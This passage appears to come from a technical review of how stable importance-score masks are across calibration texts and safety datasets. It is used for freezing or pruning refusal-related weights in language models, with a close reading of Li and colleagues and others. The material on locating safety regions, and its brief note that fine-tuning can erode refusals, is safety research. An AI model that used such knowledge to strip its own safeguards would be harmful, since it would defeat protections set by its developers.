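No mixture of these cases brings the average pairwise IoU below 0.50, and an uneven spread over the pairs can only raise it. Nogueira and colleagues prove that the average number of items two selections share depends only on how often each item is selected, which is the general rule behind this calculation. If a researcher published how many weights were in one mask, in two, and so on up to ten, readers could work out the joint overlap and the average number of weights that pairs share.

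A joint overlap of 0.29 can therefore occur in very different situations. A new dataset replaces less than 8% of a mask in the last row of the table, but a third of a mask in the row for four masks. For a developer who will freeze a single mask, this difference matters more than the joint figure, which indicates whether all ten datasets point to one common region. Li and colleagues set out to test whether they do, though they call set overlap a relatively narrow measure of consistency.

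### Correlation between complete rankings

Rank correlation avoids the cutoff altogether. The common version, Spearman's rho, takes the difference d between each weight's positions in two rankings of n weights:

rho = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Spearman's rho is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. *On the Use of Spearman's Rho* (Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown) shows that the average rho over many pairs of rankings has an expected value of 0 when the rankings are random, however many items are ranked. The measure therefore needs no further correction for chance.

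Spearman's rho is a weak measure of agreement between masks because it counts every weight equally, and at a 1% cut 99% of the weights are outside the mask. If a second ranking of the row of 4,000 weights swaps the top 40 with the next 40 and leaves the rest in place, the two masks have no weight in common. But only 80 weights have moved, by 40 places each, so the sum of d² is 128,000 and rho is 0.99999. Conversely, if the top 40 keep their places and the other 3,960 are in random order, the masks are identical but rho is only about 0.03.

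Differences between layers can also inflate rho. Suppose a model has two layers of equal size and, in both rankings, every score in the first layer is larger than every score in the second. Even if the order within each layer is random, rho over the whole model is about 0.75. Computing rho separately within each layer would give the correct answer of zero.

A high rank correlation is therefore weak evidence that a small mask is stable. It is more informative for large masks and for graded penalties, which use every weight's score.

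### A stable ranking can be useless

Ranking weights by absolute value alone ignores the calibration data, so its IoU, Kuncheva's index and rho across datasets are all 1. A random mask drawn once and reused for every dataset would also score 1. Correcting for chance doesn't change this, because it only removes the agreement expected between independent random selections.

When Aguilar froze the largest weights, accuracy on the old ability was 0.043 higher than when all weights were trained. Compared with freezing the same number of randomly chosen weights, the difference was +0.009 (standard error 0.018), or −0.017 (standard error 0.014) when the attention weights were frozen too. Neither difference is clearly different from zero, so the gain seems to have come from freezing that many weights, regardless of which ones.

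Wanda and gradient-times-weight scores both include the weight's size as a factor. That size doesn't depend on the text used to compute the scores, so some of the overlap between two masks would appear with any text. Comparing a refusal mask with one computed from unrelated text, such as recipes, helps estimate how much. If two refusal masks overlap by 0.60, and a refusal mask and a recipe mask overlap by 0.55, most of the agreement is not specific to refusals.

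Averaging can also raise the stability figure without making the selection more stable. Nogueira and colleagues show that if single rankings have stability Φ, the average of K independent rankings has stability 1 − (1 − Φ)/K, on a measure based on how much the average ranks vary. For ten random rankings, Φ is 0 and the formula gives 0.9. The average ranks vary little because they all lie near the middle of the list, but sorting the weights by them would still produce a random order. Averaging over calibration sets is a sensible way to reduce noise, but the developer should compare the final masks to check that it worked.

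Low agreement doesn't prove that a selection is bad, either. As Kuncheva points out, many different subsets may be about equally good.

### Networks trained from different starting points

Comparing masks position by position fails for networks trained from different random starting values, because the hidden units of a layer have no natural order. If two units in the same layer exchange their incoming weights and also their outgoing weights, the network's output does not change. *Convergent Learning* (2015) notes that reordering units in this way turns any trained network into many equivalent ones. A layer of ten units has 3,628,800 possible orders.

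Shuffling a model's units moves its weights to different positions but doesn't change its behaviour or any weight's score. If masks for the original and the shuffled copy each select 1% of the weights, comparing them by position could give an IoU near the chance level of 0.005. Low overlap between the masks of separately trained networks is therefore no evidence that the networks depend on different mechanisms.

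Researchers can try to line the units up first. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) describes two ways to do this. One looks for the reordering that brings the two networks' weights closest together, and the other does the same for the units' outputs on training data. Finding the best reordering of weights in a deep network is intractable (NP-hard), but *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) reports that a layer-by-layer approximation works well for wide networks. Lining up more than two networks requires a common reference. *Latent States in Neural Networks* (2026) describes each hidden unit by its incoming and outgoing weights, averages these descriptions over all training seeds, and repeatedly matches every network to the average.

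Alignment makes a comparison possible but does not guarantee that it is reliable. Two networks may spread the same computation differently across their units, in which case no one-to-one matching exists. Matching by weights also biases the comparison towards agreement when the scores include a weight's size, because it pairs units with similar weights. Some comparisons need no alignment. For example, the share of a mask that falls in each layer does not depend on the order of the units within the layer.

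## Agreement across calibration texts

A developer who wants to preserve general abilities can reasonably calibrate on almost any ordinary text, such as encyclopedia articles, web pages or short prompts. If the mask depends heavily on that choice, it is partly arbitrary. Aguilar tested this dependence directly by computing masks from separate samples of text and comparing them weight by weight. Most other evidence is indirect and comes from researchers who pruned a model with different calibration texts and tested the pruned models.

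### Overlap between samples from one source

Aguilar measured agreement on Qwen3-1.7B, using masks that contain 35.2% of the weights in every feed-forward matrix. Two random masks of that size have an IoU of about 0.21. Masks computed from two samples of 12 short English prompts had an IoU of 0.69 with the empirical Fisher score and 0.89 with the drift-value. Changing the prompts therefore replaced about 18% of the Fisher mask and 6% of the drift-value mask.

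Aguilar then varied the amount of text, making three separate draws, each at four sizes from 8 to 512 blocks. Each block was 256 tokens from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table shows the smallest and largest sizes. Its last two columns give the IoU converted with the formulas for shared weights and chance correction.

| Score | Blocks of text | IoU between draws | Share of the mask that a new draw replaces | Chance-corrected agreement |
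|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical Fisher | 8 | 0.438 | 39% | 0.40 |
| Empirical Fisher | 512 | 0.755 | 14% | 0.78 |
| Drift-value | 8 | 0.663 | 20% | 0.69 |
| Drift-value | 512 | 0.933 | 3.5% | 0.95 |

All four overlaps are far above chance. But even with 512 blocks, or about 131,000 tokens, a new draw of text changes one in seven of the weights that the Fisher score selects. Two other scores built from input activity behaved much like the drift-value, with overlaps rising from about 0.63 or 0.64 to 0.92 or 0.93.

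Using 64 times as much text should cut the random error in a score to an eighth, and the number of swapped weights should fall about as fast. But the number of swaps fell by a factor of almost six for the drift-value and less than three for Fisher. Part of the reason may be that the Fisher masks were so noisy at eight blocks. Two random masks of this size differ in 65% of their weights, so disagreement levels off towards 65% as noise grows, and the 39% measured at eight blocks understates the noise. Fisher's sensitivity to unusual passages may also have slowed the improvement.

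The amount of text alone doesn't determine how much the masks overlap. For both scores, masks from the 12 prompts (268 token positions) agreed better than masks from eight Wikipedia blocks (2,048 tokens). Perhaps two sets of short prompts resemble each other more than two sets of encyclopedia passages on unrelated subjects.

Aguilar's test with meaningless text fits that explanation. Blocks of tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary gave higher overlaps than Wikipedia for all four scores. Random tokens have no topics, so large samples of them are statistically similar and produce similar masks.

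Some of the agreement may also come from the model. *Fluctuation-based Adaptive Structured Pruning for Large Language Models* (An, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) found that certain input features in LLaMA models hardly vary between text samples. Its pruning method therefore replaces a removed feature with its average value. Such features keep activity-based rankings similar across samples, while gradients also depend on the token being predicted.

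All these overlaps compare samples from the same source. Two samples of Wikipedia share a style and a language, so the figures don't measure how well a Wikipedia mask would match one computed from program code, novels or Chinese news. The overlap between different sources could be much lower, however large the samples.

### Smaller masks and larger units

Agreement at a 35.2% cut doesn't imply the same agreement for the 1% masks common in safety work. A simple model for roughly estimating the difference assumes that the logarithms of a weight's scores on two draws are both normally distributed, with the same correlation across the whole range. The Fisher IoU of 0.755 then implies a correlation of about 0.95. Two 1% masks would therefore have an IoU of about 0.49, and a new draw would replace a third of the mask. For the drift-value at 512 blocks, the same calculation gives a 1% mask IoU of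 about 0.84. At eight blocks, it gives 0.35 for the drift-value and 0.10 for Fisher.

These estimates assume a distribution, and real scores may be more stable. If a few weights score far above all the others, they will stay in the top 1% despite the noise. This effect could be strongest for the drift-value, because language models have a few very large input features. Developers can check by computing the overlap at the cutoff they intend to use.

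*One Loop, Two Gains* (2026) compares small masks from several networks that start with identical weights but train on different selections of examples. It prunes each network to the top 5% of its weights. The overlap between masks fell sharply after the first round but stayed well above the 0.026 expected by chance. The training data changed the weights as well as their ranking, so the masks probably disagree more than they would if only the calibration text had changed.

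Rankings of larger units seem to be more stable. *Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026) scores whole layers of LLaMA-3-8B on web text, instructions, mathematics and code. Scores from about 500 samples were close to those from 3,000, and the sets of relevant and irrelevant layers stayed consistent. A layer's score reflects the combined effect of millions of weights, which averages out much of the noise. A ranking of a few dozen layers also has far fewer near-ties than a ranking of millions of weights. Freezing whole layers therefore gives a more repeatable but much cruder selection.

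### Pruning with different calibration texts

Early work on pruning language models treated the calibration text as unimportant. Researchers usually took 128 random passages from C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and checked that the pruned model's perplexity changed little between samples.

Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, tested that assumption on nine models with 6.7 to 33 billion parameters. They drew ten separate calibration sets, each with 128 passages of 2,048 tokens, from each of five sources: C4, news articles, Wikipedia and two collections of training text for language models. They pruned with Wanda and SparseGPT, removing two of every four consecutive weights, and tested the pruned models on ten tasks.

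Accuracy on single tasks varied a lot, even between samples from the same source. With SparseGPT and ten samples of C4, the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it ranged from 66.4% to 73.0%. The average over all ten tasks was steadier, at 53.9% with a standard deviation of 0.4 points.

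Perplexity was an especially poor guide to accuracy. Williams and Aletras pruned Vicuna-7B, a chat model based on LLaMA, using ten different samples of news articles. The ten pruned models had a mean perplexity of 12.72 with a standard deviation of only 0.18, but their BoolQ scores ranged from 57.0% to 71.6%. Perplexity and accuracy could also favour different calibration sources. For LLaMA-7B pruned with SparseGPT, Wikipedia gave the best perplexity of the five sources, measured on Wikipedia text, but the worst average accuracy.

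Bandari, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Is C4 Dataset Optimal for Pruning?*, used Wanda to prune half the weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B and tested it on nine tasks. Calibrating on four general text collections gave average accuracies between 36.2% and 38.2%, compared with 45.4% before pruning. Accuracy varied much less between repeated samples from one collection, where two standard deviations were at most 0.6 points. The best collection, the Pile, was therefore ahead by more than sampling noise, though the collections gave almost equal accuracies with SparseGPT.

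The gap widened when Bandari and colleagues removed 70% of the weights, with average accuracy ranging from 11.6% to 17.1% across calibration texts. On e-SNLI, another test of how two sentences relate, accuracy was 6.9% with one web collection and 32.5% with the Pile. These models were badly damaged, so the figures are better evidence of how pruning fails with different texts than of which text is good.

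Ding, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran more varied tests in *Revisiting Large Language Model Pruning using Neuron Semantic Attribution*, comparing nine calibration sets on 24 datasets, and found that the choice of set can have a large effect. A Meta OPT model with about seven billion parameters, pruned with Wanda, classified Yelp reviews as positive or negative with 77.4% accuracy under one calibration set and 55.1% under another. Guessing would give about 50% if the two labels are equally common.

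Ding and colleagues suggest that pruning removes weights that handle emotional words. In one Llama 2 model pruned with C4, a neuron's activation on the word "badly" fell from 0.211 to 0.008. The explanation is plausible, but observing a drop in one neuron's activation doesn't show that the drop caused the wrong answers.

Matching the calibration text to the task does not reliably help. Bandari and colleagues found that the best calibration data for a task often came from a different task. For example, Llama 2-Chat scored 55.4% on e-SNLI after calibration on e-SNLI examples and 59.6% after calibration on WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test.

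More recent work chooses the calibration set deliberately. *NIRVANA* (Ai, Wei and colleagues, 2025) prunes whole neurons and attention heads with a gradient-times-weight score, and picks the calibration subset that keeps the pruned model's outputs closest to the original's. *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning* (2026) argues for calibration sets that cover several capabilities instead of a single source, and scores code and mathematics separately. Either approach may produce a better model, but the ranking is still just as sensitive to the text, because fixing the sample only hides the variation that other samples would reveal.

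### Meaningless text in pruning and in freezing

Calibrating on nonsense text harms pruning far more than it seems to harm freezing. When Bandari and colleagues calibrated Wanda on random letters and digits, average accuracy was 27.8%, compared with 38.2% for the Pile. Rows of dots gave 22.4%. Accuracy was only 20.5% when each passage contained a single school mathematics problem followed by padding tokens, but 38.0% when questions and answers filled the passages. In the padded version, most of the positions where Wanda measured input activity held no text.

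By contrast, Aguilar's masks from random tokens preserved old abilities about as well as masks from Wikipedia. Accuracy was 0.002 higher with random tokens for the drift-value and 0.012 higher with Wikipedia for Fisher. Both differences were below the threshold Aguilar set for a clear result.

The two findings are compatible. If Wanda gives an important weight too low a score, pruning deletes the weight, while a freezing method with the same error only leaves it free to move a little. The nonsense texts also differ, because random tokens include whole words and cover the model's entire vocabulary, while rows of dots activate a narrow set of features. Pruning results may therefore exaggerate how much the calibration text matters for freezing.

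### Why averages barely move

Average scores vary much less than scores on some individual tasks because the tasks don't all rise and fall together. For LLaMA-7B with SparseGPT, the nine-point range on RTE corresponds to a standard deviation of about 3 points, and the range on BoolQ to about 2, if the ten results for each task are roughly normally distributed. If the two tasks vary independently, they give a ten-task average a standard deviation of √(3² + 2²) / 10, or 0.36 points. Williams and Aletras report 0.4, so these two tasks could account for nearly all the variation in the average.

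Changing the source of the calibration text can also help one task and hurt another. When Bandari and colleagues switched from the Pile to WinoGrande examples, Llama 2-Chat gained 5.8 points on e-SNLI and lost 9.0 on a set of arithmetic problems. The average over nine tasks fell by only 0.7 points.

RTE, BoolQ and Yelp probably vary so much because they offer only two answers. A pruned model may give both answers almost equal probability on many questions. A slightly different mask can then shift those probabilities in the same direction, changing hundreds of answers at once. RTE also has considerably fewer questions than the other tests, as Williams and Aletras point out, which makes its scores noisier.

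Some tasks look stable only because the model can't do them. On WinoGrande, which has two options per question, Llama 2-Chat scored 51.2% before pruning and between 51.3% and 51.4% after pruning with any of the four text collections. Accuracy was already near chance, so pruning could hardly lower it, and the steady score provides no information about the mask.

### Why similar accuracy does not imply similar masks

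Williams and Aletras, like Bandari and colleagues, measured what the pruned models could do and didn't compare their masks. Differences in performance can indicate that the masks differ, but similar performance doesn't show that the masks are similar.

Wanda deletes some weights and leaves the others unchanged, so the mask fully determines the pruned model. If two Wanda models made from the same original differ in accuracy, their masks must differ, though perhaps only in a few influential weights. SparseGPT also uses the calibration text to adjust the weights it keeps, so two SparseGPT models could behave differently even with identical masks. This may be one reason why average accuracy varied more across calibration sets with SparseGPT (by 2.4 to 4.8 points, depending on the model) than with Wanda (by 0.6 to 2.9 points).

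Two pruned models can be equally accurate with almost any overlap between the weights they keep. Suppose a method keeps the two highest-scoring weights in each group of four, and one group has scores of 9, 5.1, 5.0 and 1. It keeps the weights scoring 9 and 5.1. On another text, the middle two scores change slightly and swap order, so it keeps the 9 and the other middle weight. The deleted weights have almost the same total score both times, and the two models may perform equally well. But if this happened in every group, the two masks would share only half their kept weights, the same as two random selections of two weights per group would share on average.

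Even a measured overlap between masks that prune half the weights would leave the stability of a 1% protection mask uncertain.

### Resampling in the search for circuits

More direct evidence about gradient-based selections comes from research on circuits, which are small sets of connections between a model's components that carry out a particular task. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) introduced EAP-IG, a common method for finding circuits. It uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, averages the estimates over examples and selects a set of high-scoring connections. The procedure for making a mask is very similar, but it scores parameters instead of connections.

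In earlier work described in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026), EAP-IG found significantly different circuits when researchers drew new examples from the same distribution. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) traces such instability to estimating a score on each input, averaging the scores over a limited dataset, and using a cutoff to select the circuit. The averaging and the cutoff turn small fluctuations in the scores into visible differences between circuits.

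A more accurate score would still vary with the calibration text. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* also measures the effect of each intervention exactly, rather than estimating it from gradients, and the scores still varied from input to input. Exact measurement was feasible only for GPT-2 small, an early model, on two simple tasks, but the result suggests that some of the variation in importance scores reflects real differences between examples. Those differences will affect any method that averages over a limited sample.

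A better method can reduce the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a replacement called CEAP and tests it on four models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. CEAP circuits from different samples overlapped more than EAP-IG circuits did, or about as much, and reproduced the full model's behaviour about as well. The paper also reports that different sentence templates for the same task activate different circuits, and recommends searching for each circuit separately. Where that is true, samples disagree partly because they contain different templates, and a larger sample that mixes templates would give a stable ranking that blends several circuits.

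Circuits that differ in structure may still perform equally well on the same inputs. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses EAP-IG to find circuits for different groups of inputs in five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. At every circuit size, a circuit found on one group performed no better on that group than circuits found on the others. The comparison is weak for the smallest circuits because, in the four larger models, they kept only 2% to 15% of the full model's accuracy, which leaves little room for an advantage to appear.

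The circuits may also differ mostly in their marginal connections. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* acknowledges that a weighted measure might reveal a stable core surrounded by less stable connections. Researchers could check whether weight masks follow the same pattern by reporting the overlap at several cutoffs. A high overlap in the top 0.1% of weights and a lower one in the top 1% would mean that new text mostly changes which marginal weights are selected.

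## Agreement across safety datasets

A safety mask has to come from narrower text than a mask for general abilities. The calibration set must contain harmful requests, usually paired with refusals, and public collections of such requests differ in phrasing and in the harms they cover. Li and colleagues tested how much these differences matter by applying four published methods for finding a model's "safety region", most of them with ten datasets, and measuring how much the selected parameters overlapped.

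### The test of "convergent identifiability"

Li and colleagues set three conditions for a safety region. Changing the region must change how the model responds to harmful requests (reliability) but leave its other abilities intact (locality). Any safety dataset must also lead to the same region, even if one dataset covers cybercrime and another covers drugs (convergent identifiability). Earlier researchers had tested the first two conditions to some extent but not the third, because they used a single dataset or drew several samples without comparing the results. If a method fully met the third condition, the regions it found from different datasets would have an IoU of exactly 1.

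The four methods select parameters of different kinds:

- SNIP and Wanda scores, used as Wei and colleagues used them, select the top few percent of single weights in each matrix from 128 harmful requests with short refusals.
- SafeNeuron scores a neuron by how much the model's internal activity changes when the neuron is removed. For each request it takes the top 1,000 or 2,000 neurons in a matrix, and it keeps those that appear consistently across 200 requests.
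- NLSR trains LoRA matrices on 2,000 examples to build its reference model with exaggerated safety, simplifies those matrices, and selects the largest 20% of their entries.
- SafeLayer looks for a block of consecutive layers in the middle of the model.

For the first three methods, one of the ten datasets came from the method's original paper, and the other nine were samples of the same size from PKU-SafeRLHF, a large collection of questions and answers with harm labels. For SNIP and Wanda, the original dataset came from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions.

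### How much ten masks share

The table gives the joint overlap of the ten masks. Each range covers three or four models and, for SNIP and Wanda, several cutoffs.

| Method | What it selects | Joint IoU of ten masks |
|---|---|---|
| SNIP | Single weights | 0.28 to 0.46 |
| Wanda | Single weights | 0.55 to 0.72 |
| SafeNeuron | Rows or columns of matrices | 0.48 to 0.62 |
| NLSR | Entries of LoRA matrices | 0.01 to 0.45 |

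All these values are far above chance, which is practically zero for ten masks. They are also well below 1, and Li and colleagues describe most of them as low to moderate.

The lowest value, 0.01, came from NLSR on a Mistral model with seven billion parameters. It is weak evidence about importance scores because NLSR trains a new pair of LoRA matrices for every dataset, so the comparison is between ten trained add-ons, whereas the other methods measure one fixed model ten times. Many different pairs of LoRA matrices also have the same product, and only the product affects the model, so the matrices can differ without changing the model, just as hidden units can be reordered. If the training runs began from different random values, entries in the same position may not have corresponded at all.

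For SNIP and Wanda, the overlap rose steadily as the cutoff became looser. These are the values for two Llama 2 chat models:

| Share of weights selected | SNIP, 7B | SNIP, 13B | Wanda, 7B | Wanda, 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.29 | 0.28 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| 3% | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| 6% | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 9% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.70 |

A constant amount of noise would produce this pattern, because the same noise causes more disagreement when the cutoff is tighter. If the logarithms of the scores are normally distributed and any two datasets give equally correlated scores, as assumed in the estimate for Aguilar's masks, a joint overlap of 0.29 at a 1% cut implies a correlation of about 0.98. With that correlation, the predicted overlap at a 9% cut is 0.43, and the measured value was 0.42. For Wanda, the same procedure gives a predicted overlap of 0.68 at 9%, and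 the measured value was 0.72. The weights selected at 1% therefore need not be noisier than those selected at 9%.

This also means the methods in the first table can't be ranked fairly by their overlap. SafeNeuron starts from about a quarter of the rows in some matrices of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, while SNIP and Wanda at a 1% cut select far fewer weights. Part of SafeNeuron's advantage over SNIP may come from its larger selection.

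A developer freezes one mask, so agreement between two masks matters more than agreement among ten. By the ten-mask calculation, the joint overlap of 0.29 for SNIP implies an average pairwise overlap of at least 0.50, and the 0.57 for Wanda implies at least 0.73. Under the noise model, the pairwise overlaps would be higher, at about 0.64 for SNIP and 0.81 for Wanda. In that case, switching to a new dataset would change roughly 22% of a 1% SNIP mask and 10% of a 1% Wanda mask. These changes are substantial, but much smaller than the joint overlaps might suggest.

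Larger datasets might further reduce the differences between masks. Li and colleagues kept each method's original sample size, and 128 refusals of a few words each contain far less text than the 131,000 tokens in Aguilar's largest samples. Comparing more datasets can't show whether larger samples would reduce the noise, because the overlap shared by all the masks can't increase as masks are added. A direct test would compute each mask from ten or a hundred times as many requests and check whether pairs of masks agree better.

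### The search for safety layers

SafeLayer works in two stages, and only the first gave consistent results. In that stage, a researcher runs pairs of questions through the model and compares each layer's outputs at the last token. Some pairs have two harmless questions, and others have one harmless and one harmful. In the early layers, both kinds of pair look equally similar. The difference in similarity grows in the middle layers and levels off in the late layers. Li and colleagues found these three phases at nearly the same layers with all ten sets of harmful questions.

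Stage two is supposed to find the exact boundaries of the safety region. It multiplies all the weights in a candidate block of layers by a constant and counts how many harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program), the model refuses. If adding a layer to the block raises the number of refusals, the layer belongs to the safety region. When the method scales the weights down instead, the researcher looks for the lowest number of refusals.

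The code for counting refusals was not available, so Li and colleagues rebuilt that step twice, once with a list of refusal phrases and once with GPT-4 as a judge. Neither version reproduced the published number of refusals for the unmodified Llama 2 model. For Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, the lowest count came at about the last layer, which did not match the published boundary. They then repeated the search with two other sets of 731 dangerous-sounding questions. Refusals peaked at layers 16, 20, 24 and 29 for Llama 2, and at layers 13, 16 and 28 for Llama 3.

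A faulty judge probably doesn't explain this, because GPT-4's labels agreed closely with a human's on 100 answers from each model (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was between 0.88 and 0.98). The original researchers may still have counted refusals differently. But different question sets led to different boundaries even with the same judge, and that is a problem whether or not the original count can be reproduced.

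Stage one is better, though coarse, evidence of stability. It locates the layers where the model's internal activity begins to differ between harmful and harmless questions, but not the weights that turn this difference into a refusal.

### Subtracting weights that ordinary tasks use

Wei and colleagues isolate the weights that contribute only to safety by subtracting one mask from another:

isolated region = top q% on safety data − top p% on utility data

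Wei and colleagues took their utility data from Alpaca-Cleaned, a set of ordinary instructions and answers, and removed safety-related examples by searching for sensitive phrases. They tried many combinations of p and q, with values between 0.1% and 90%.

Li and colleagues applied the same subtraction to all ten masks from each method, and the overlap fell every time. For SNIP on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, removing the top 2% of utility weights from a 1% safety mask lowered the joint IoU from 0.29 to 0.18. Across all settings and models, the overlap after subtraction ranged from 0.15 to 0.26 for SNIP, 0.25 to 0.37 for Wanda, 0.14 to 0.19 for SafeNeuron, and 0.001 to 0.09 for NLSR.

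The fall could happen without the measurements becoming noisier. In the imaginary row, two masks of 40 weights shared 36 and had an IoU of 0.82. Now suppose that the 20 highest-scoring weights are in both masks and also rank high on harmless instructions. Subtraction removes these stable weights from both masks and leaves the ones near the cutoff. Each mask still has the same four weights that the other lacks, but the masks now share only 16 weights out of 24, so the IoU drops to 0.67.

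This will happen whenever the weights that matter most for refusals also matter for ordinary tasks, and the published figures show that many of them do. Take the ten SNIP masks again and suppose that their union contains 1,000 weights, of which 290 are in all ten. Li and colleagues subtracted the same utility mask from every safety mask, so subtraction removes some number c of the 290 common weights and some number r of the other 710. The new overlap is

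(290 − c) / (1,000 − c − r) = 0.18

If r is zero, c is 134, which is 46% of the common weights, and c increases with r. So at least 46% of the weights that all ten safety datasets selected were also in the top 2% on harmless instructions. The next table applies this calculation to each method.

| Method and model | Joint IoU before subtraction | After | Smallest possible share of the common parameters that also rank high on harmless tasks |
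|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP, top 1% minus top 1%, Llama 2 7B | 0.29 | 0.20 | 39% |
| Wanda, top 1% minus top 1%, Llama 2 7B | 0.57 | 0.31 | 66% |
| SafeNeuron, Llama 2 7B | 0.62 | 0.16 | 88% |
| NLSR, Llama 3 8B | 0.39 | 0.08 | 86% |

Most of the agreement between Wanda masks therefore came from weights that a mask for ordinary instructions would also select, which is expected because the Wanda score depends so little on the text. For SafeNeuron, the share was at least 82% on all four models. A method can look stable across safety datasets largely because it selects the parts of the model that are active on almost any text.

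A parameter that appears in both lists may not do the same thing in both settings. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) located neurons by comparing the activity of models while they generated text. They restored 90% of a model's safety performance by intervening on about 5% of its neurons. The key neurons for safety and helpfulness overlapped significantly, but the two behaviours needed different activity patterns in the shared neurons. Chen and colleagues use this difference to explain the "alignment tax", the loss of usefulness that often comes with safety training. The difference would also explain how ordinary fine-tuning can damage refusals, since a change that suits one pattern may disturb the other.

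The overlap after subtraction may even be too high, because all ten masks had the same utility mask subtracted and errors in that mask couldn't make them disagree. A second developer would probably draw new utility examples as well, which would add another source of difference between the two isolated regions.

Subtraction also makes more sense for deletion than for freezing, because deleting a shared weight damages ordinary abilities, while freezing it protects both those abilities and refusals. Subtracting before freezing gives the model more freedom to learn the new task but leaves some of the weights that refusals depend on free to change. Unless the new task needs that freedom, the full safety mask is the better choice because it is more reproducible and more complete.

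### Different sources and different harms

Li and colleagues compared the ten datasets by converting each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, averaging these lists over each dataset, and comparing the averages. The nine samples from PKU-SafeRLHF were almost identical by this measure, while the original dataset differed slightly from all of them.

That small difference visibly affected the overlap. For SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, after subtraction, Li and colleagues added the datasets one at a time and recomputed the joint overlap. When they started with the original dataset and finished with a PKU-SafeRLHF sample, the last addition lowered the overlap by only 3.3%, and the curve seemed to be levelling off. When they reversed the order, adding the original dataset last lowered the overlap by 23.7%. Pairs that included the original dataset also had an IoU at least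 0.10 lower than any other pair.

Both orders end at the same ten-way overlap of 0.19, so the overlap of the nine similar datasets was about 0.19 / (1 − 0.237), or 0.25. The change of source therefore accounts for the fall from 0.25 to 0.19. Most of the disagreement in this case had already appeared among the nine samples, even though their content was almost the same.

SafeNeuron's selection rule may contribute to it. A neuron has to score high consistently across 200 requests, so a few unusual requests in a sample could exclude neurons that rank high on all the others. Averaging the scores would be less sensitive to unusual requests.

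Li and colleagues then built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm, five for SNIP and Wanda (cybercrime, drugs, national security, human trafficking and violence) and twelve for SafeNeuron. They tested whether datasets with similar meanings gave similar masks. The correlation between similarity in meaning and mask overlap was 0.51 to 0.77 for SNIP and Wanda, but only 0.12 to 0.28 for SafeNeuron.

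The evidence for agreement is stronger for Wanda than for SNIP. Five datasets form only ten pairs, and for SNIP on the smaller Llama 2 model the p-values were between 0.10 and 0.13, so correlations that large could easily arise by chance. The p-values were about 0.03 for SNIP on the 13-billion-parameter model and 0.01 for Wanda on both models. Even these may be too low, because each dataset appears in four of the ten pairs, so the pairs are not independent.

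A Wanda mask depends on the subject of the request even though Wei and colleagues count only the tokens of the response and the refusals are nearly the same everywhere. The attention layers pass information from the request to each response token, so the features active during "I am sorry" can differ between a question about drugs and one about hacking.

This result gives developers a reason to include many kinds of harm in the calibration set, because a mask computed from cybercrime requests is likely to miss some of the weights that a mask computed from drug requests would select.

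### Does low overlap rule out a safety region?

Li and colleagues' narrower conclusion is that current methods do not reliably identify the same region from different datasets. Their measurements support this, even allowing for the fact that joint overlap exaggerates disagreement. If two developers each drew 128 requests and froze 1% of the weights by SNIP score, their masks would probably differ in about a fifth of the selected weights.

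The evidence does not fully support the broad conclusion that safety regions, as these methods define them, are unlikely to be an intrinsic part of the model. Estimates from limited samples vary, so no real method would reach an IoU of 1 even if the model had a definite safety region. Similarly, a list of the 1,000 tallest people in a country would change between surveys with imperfect measurements, even though every person has a definite height.

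They offer three other explanations for their results. A safety region might be a rough area without a precise boundary. The parts of the model that produce refusals might vary with the request. Or when a developer freezes one set of neurons, others might take over a similar function. The first explanation fits the SNIP and Wanda figures well, since constant noise around a cutoff predicts how the overlap rises with mask size. The correlations with subject matter give some support to the second. The overlap figures have little bearing on the third, because it concerns what happens after freezing.

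The largest gap, which Li and colleagues acknowledge, is that they compared lists of parameters but not the effects of protecting those parameters. To measure these effects, a researcher could compute one mask from AdvBench and another from PKU-SafeRLHF, freeze each in turn during the same fine-tuning run, and test both models on harmful requests from both sources. If the results were equal, the weights that differ between the masks would be interchangeable and the instability would be harmless. If each mask protected refusals only on its own source, even a modest difference between masks would be a serious problem. Li and colleagues present their findings as a diagnosis of consistency, not a refutation of the methods' reported successes, although published results on freezing do conflict.

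### Whether safety has directions of its own

Researchers have also looked for safety in directions, which are patterns of changes to many weights, instead of in single weights. A set of directions defines a subspace. Some defences are based on the assumption that safety training moved the weights within a small subspace, and are designed to keep fine-tuning from disturbing it. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on five Llama and Qwen models with about one to seven billion parameters.

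They subtracted the weights of each base model from those of its safety-trained version and extracted the main directions of the difference. As a more specific alternative, they also trained the base models only on safe answers and used the resulting difference in weights. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on mathematics problems or on harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new weight change that lay within the main directions.

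Projecting the change from either harmful or mathematics training onto those directions removed about as much of it as projecting it onto random directions, so neither change was concentrated in them. The part that remained was unusually effective in both cases. It improved mathematics more than an equally large part along random directions, and it also made the model more harmful. Directions specific to safety should have mattered more for harmful training than for mathematics. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that the model is generally sensitive in these directions.

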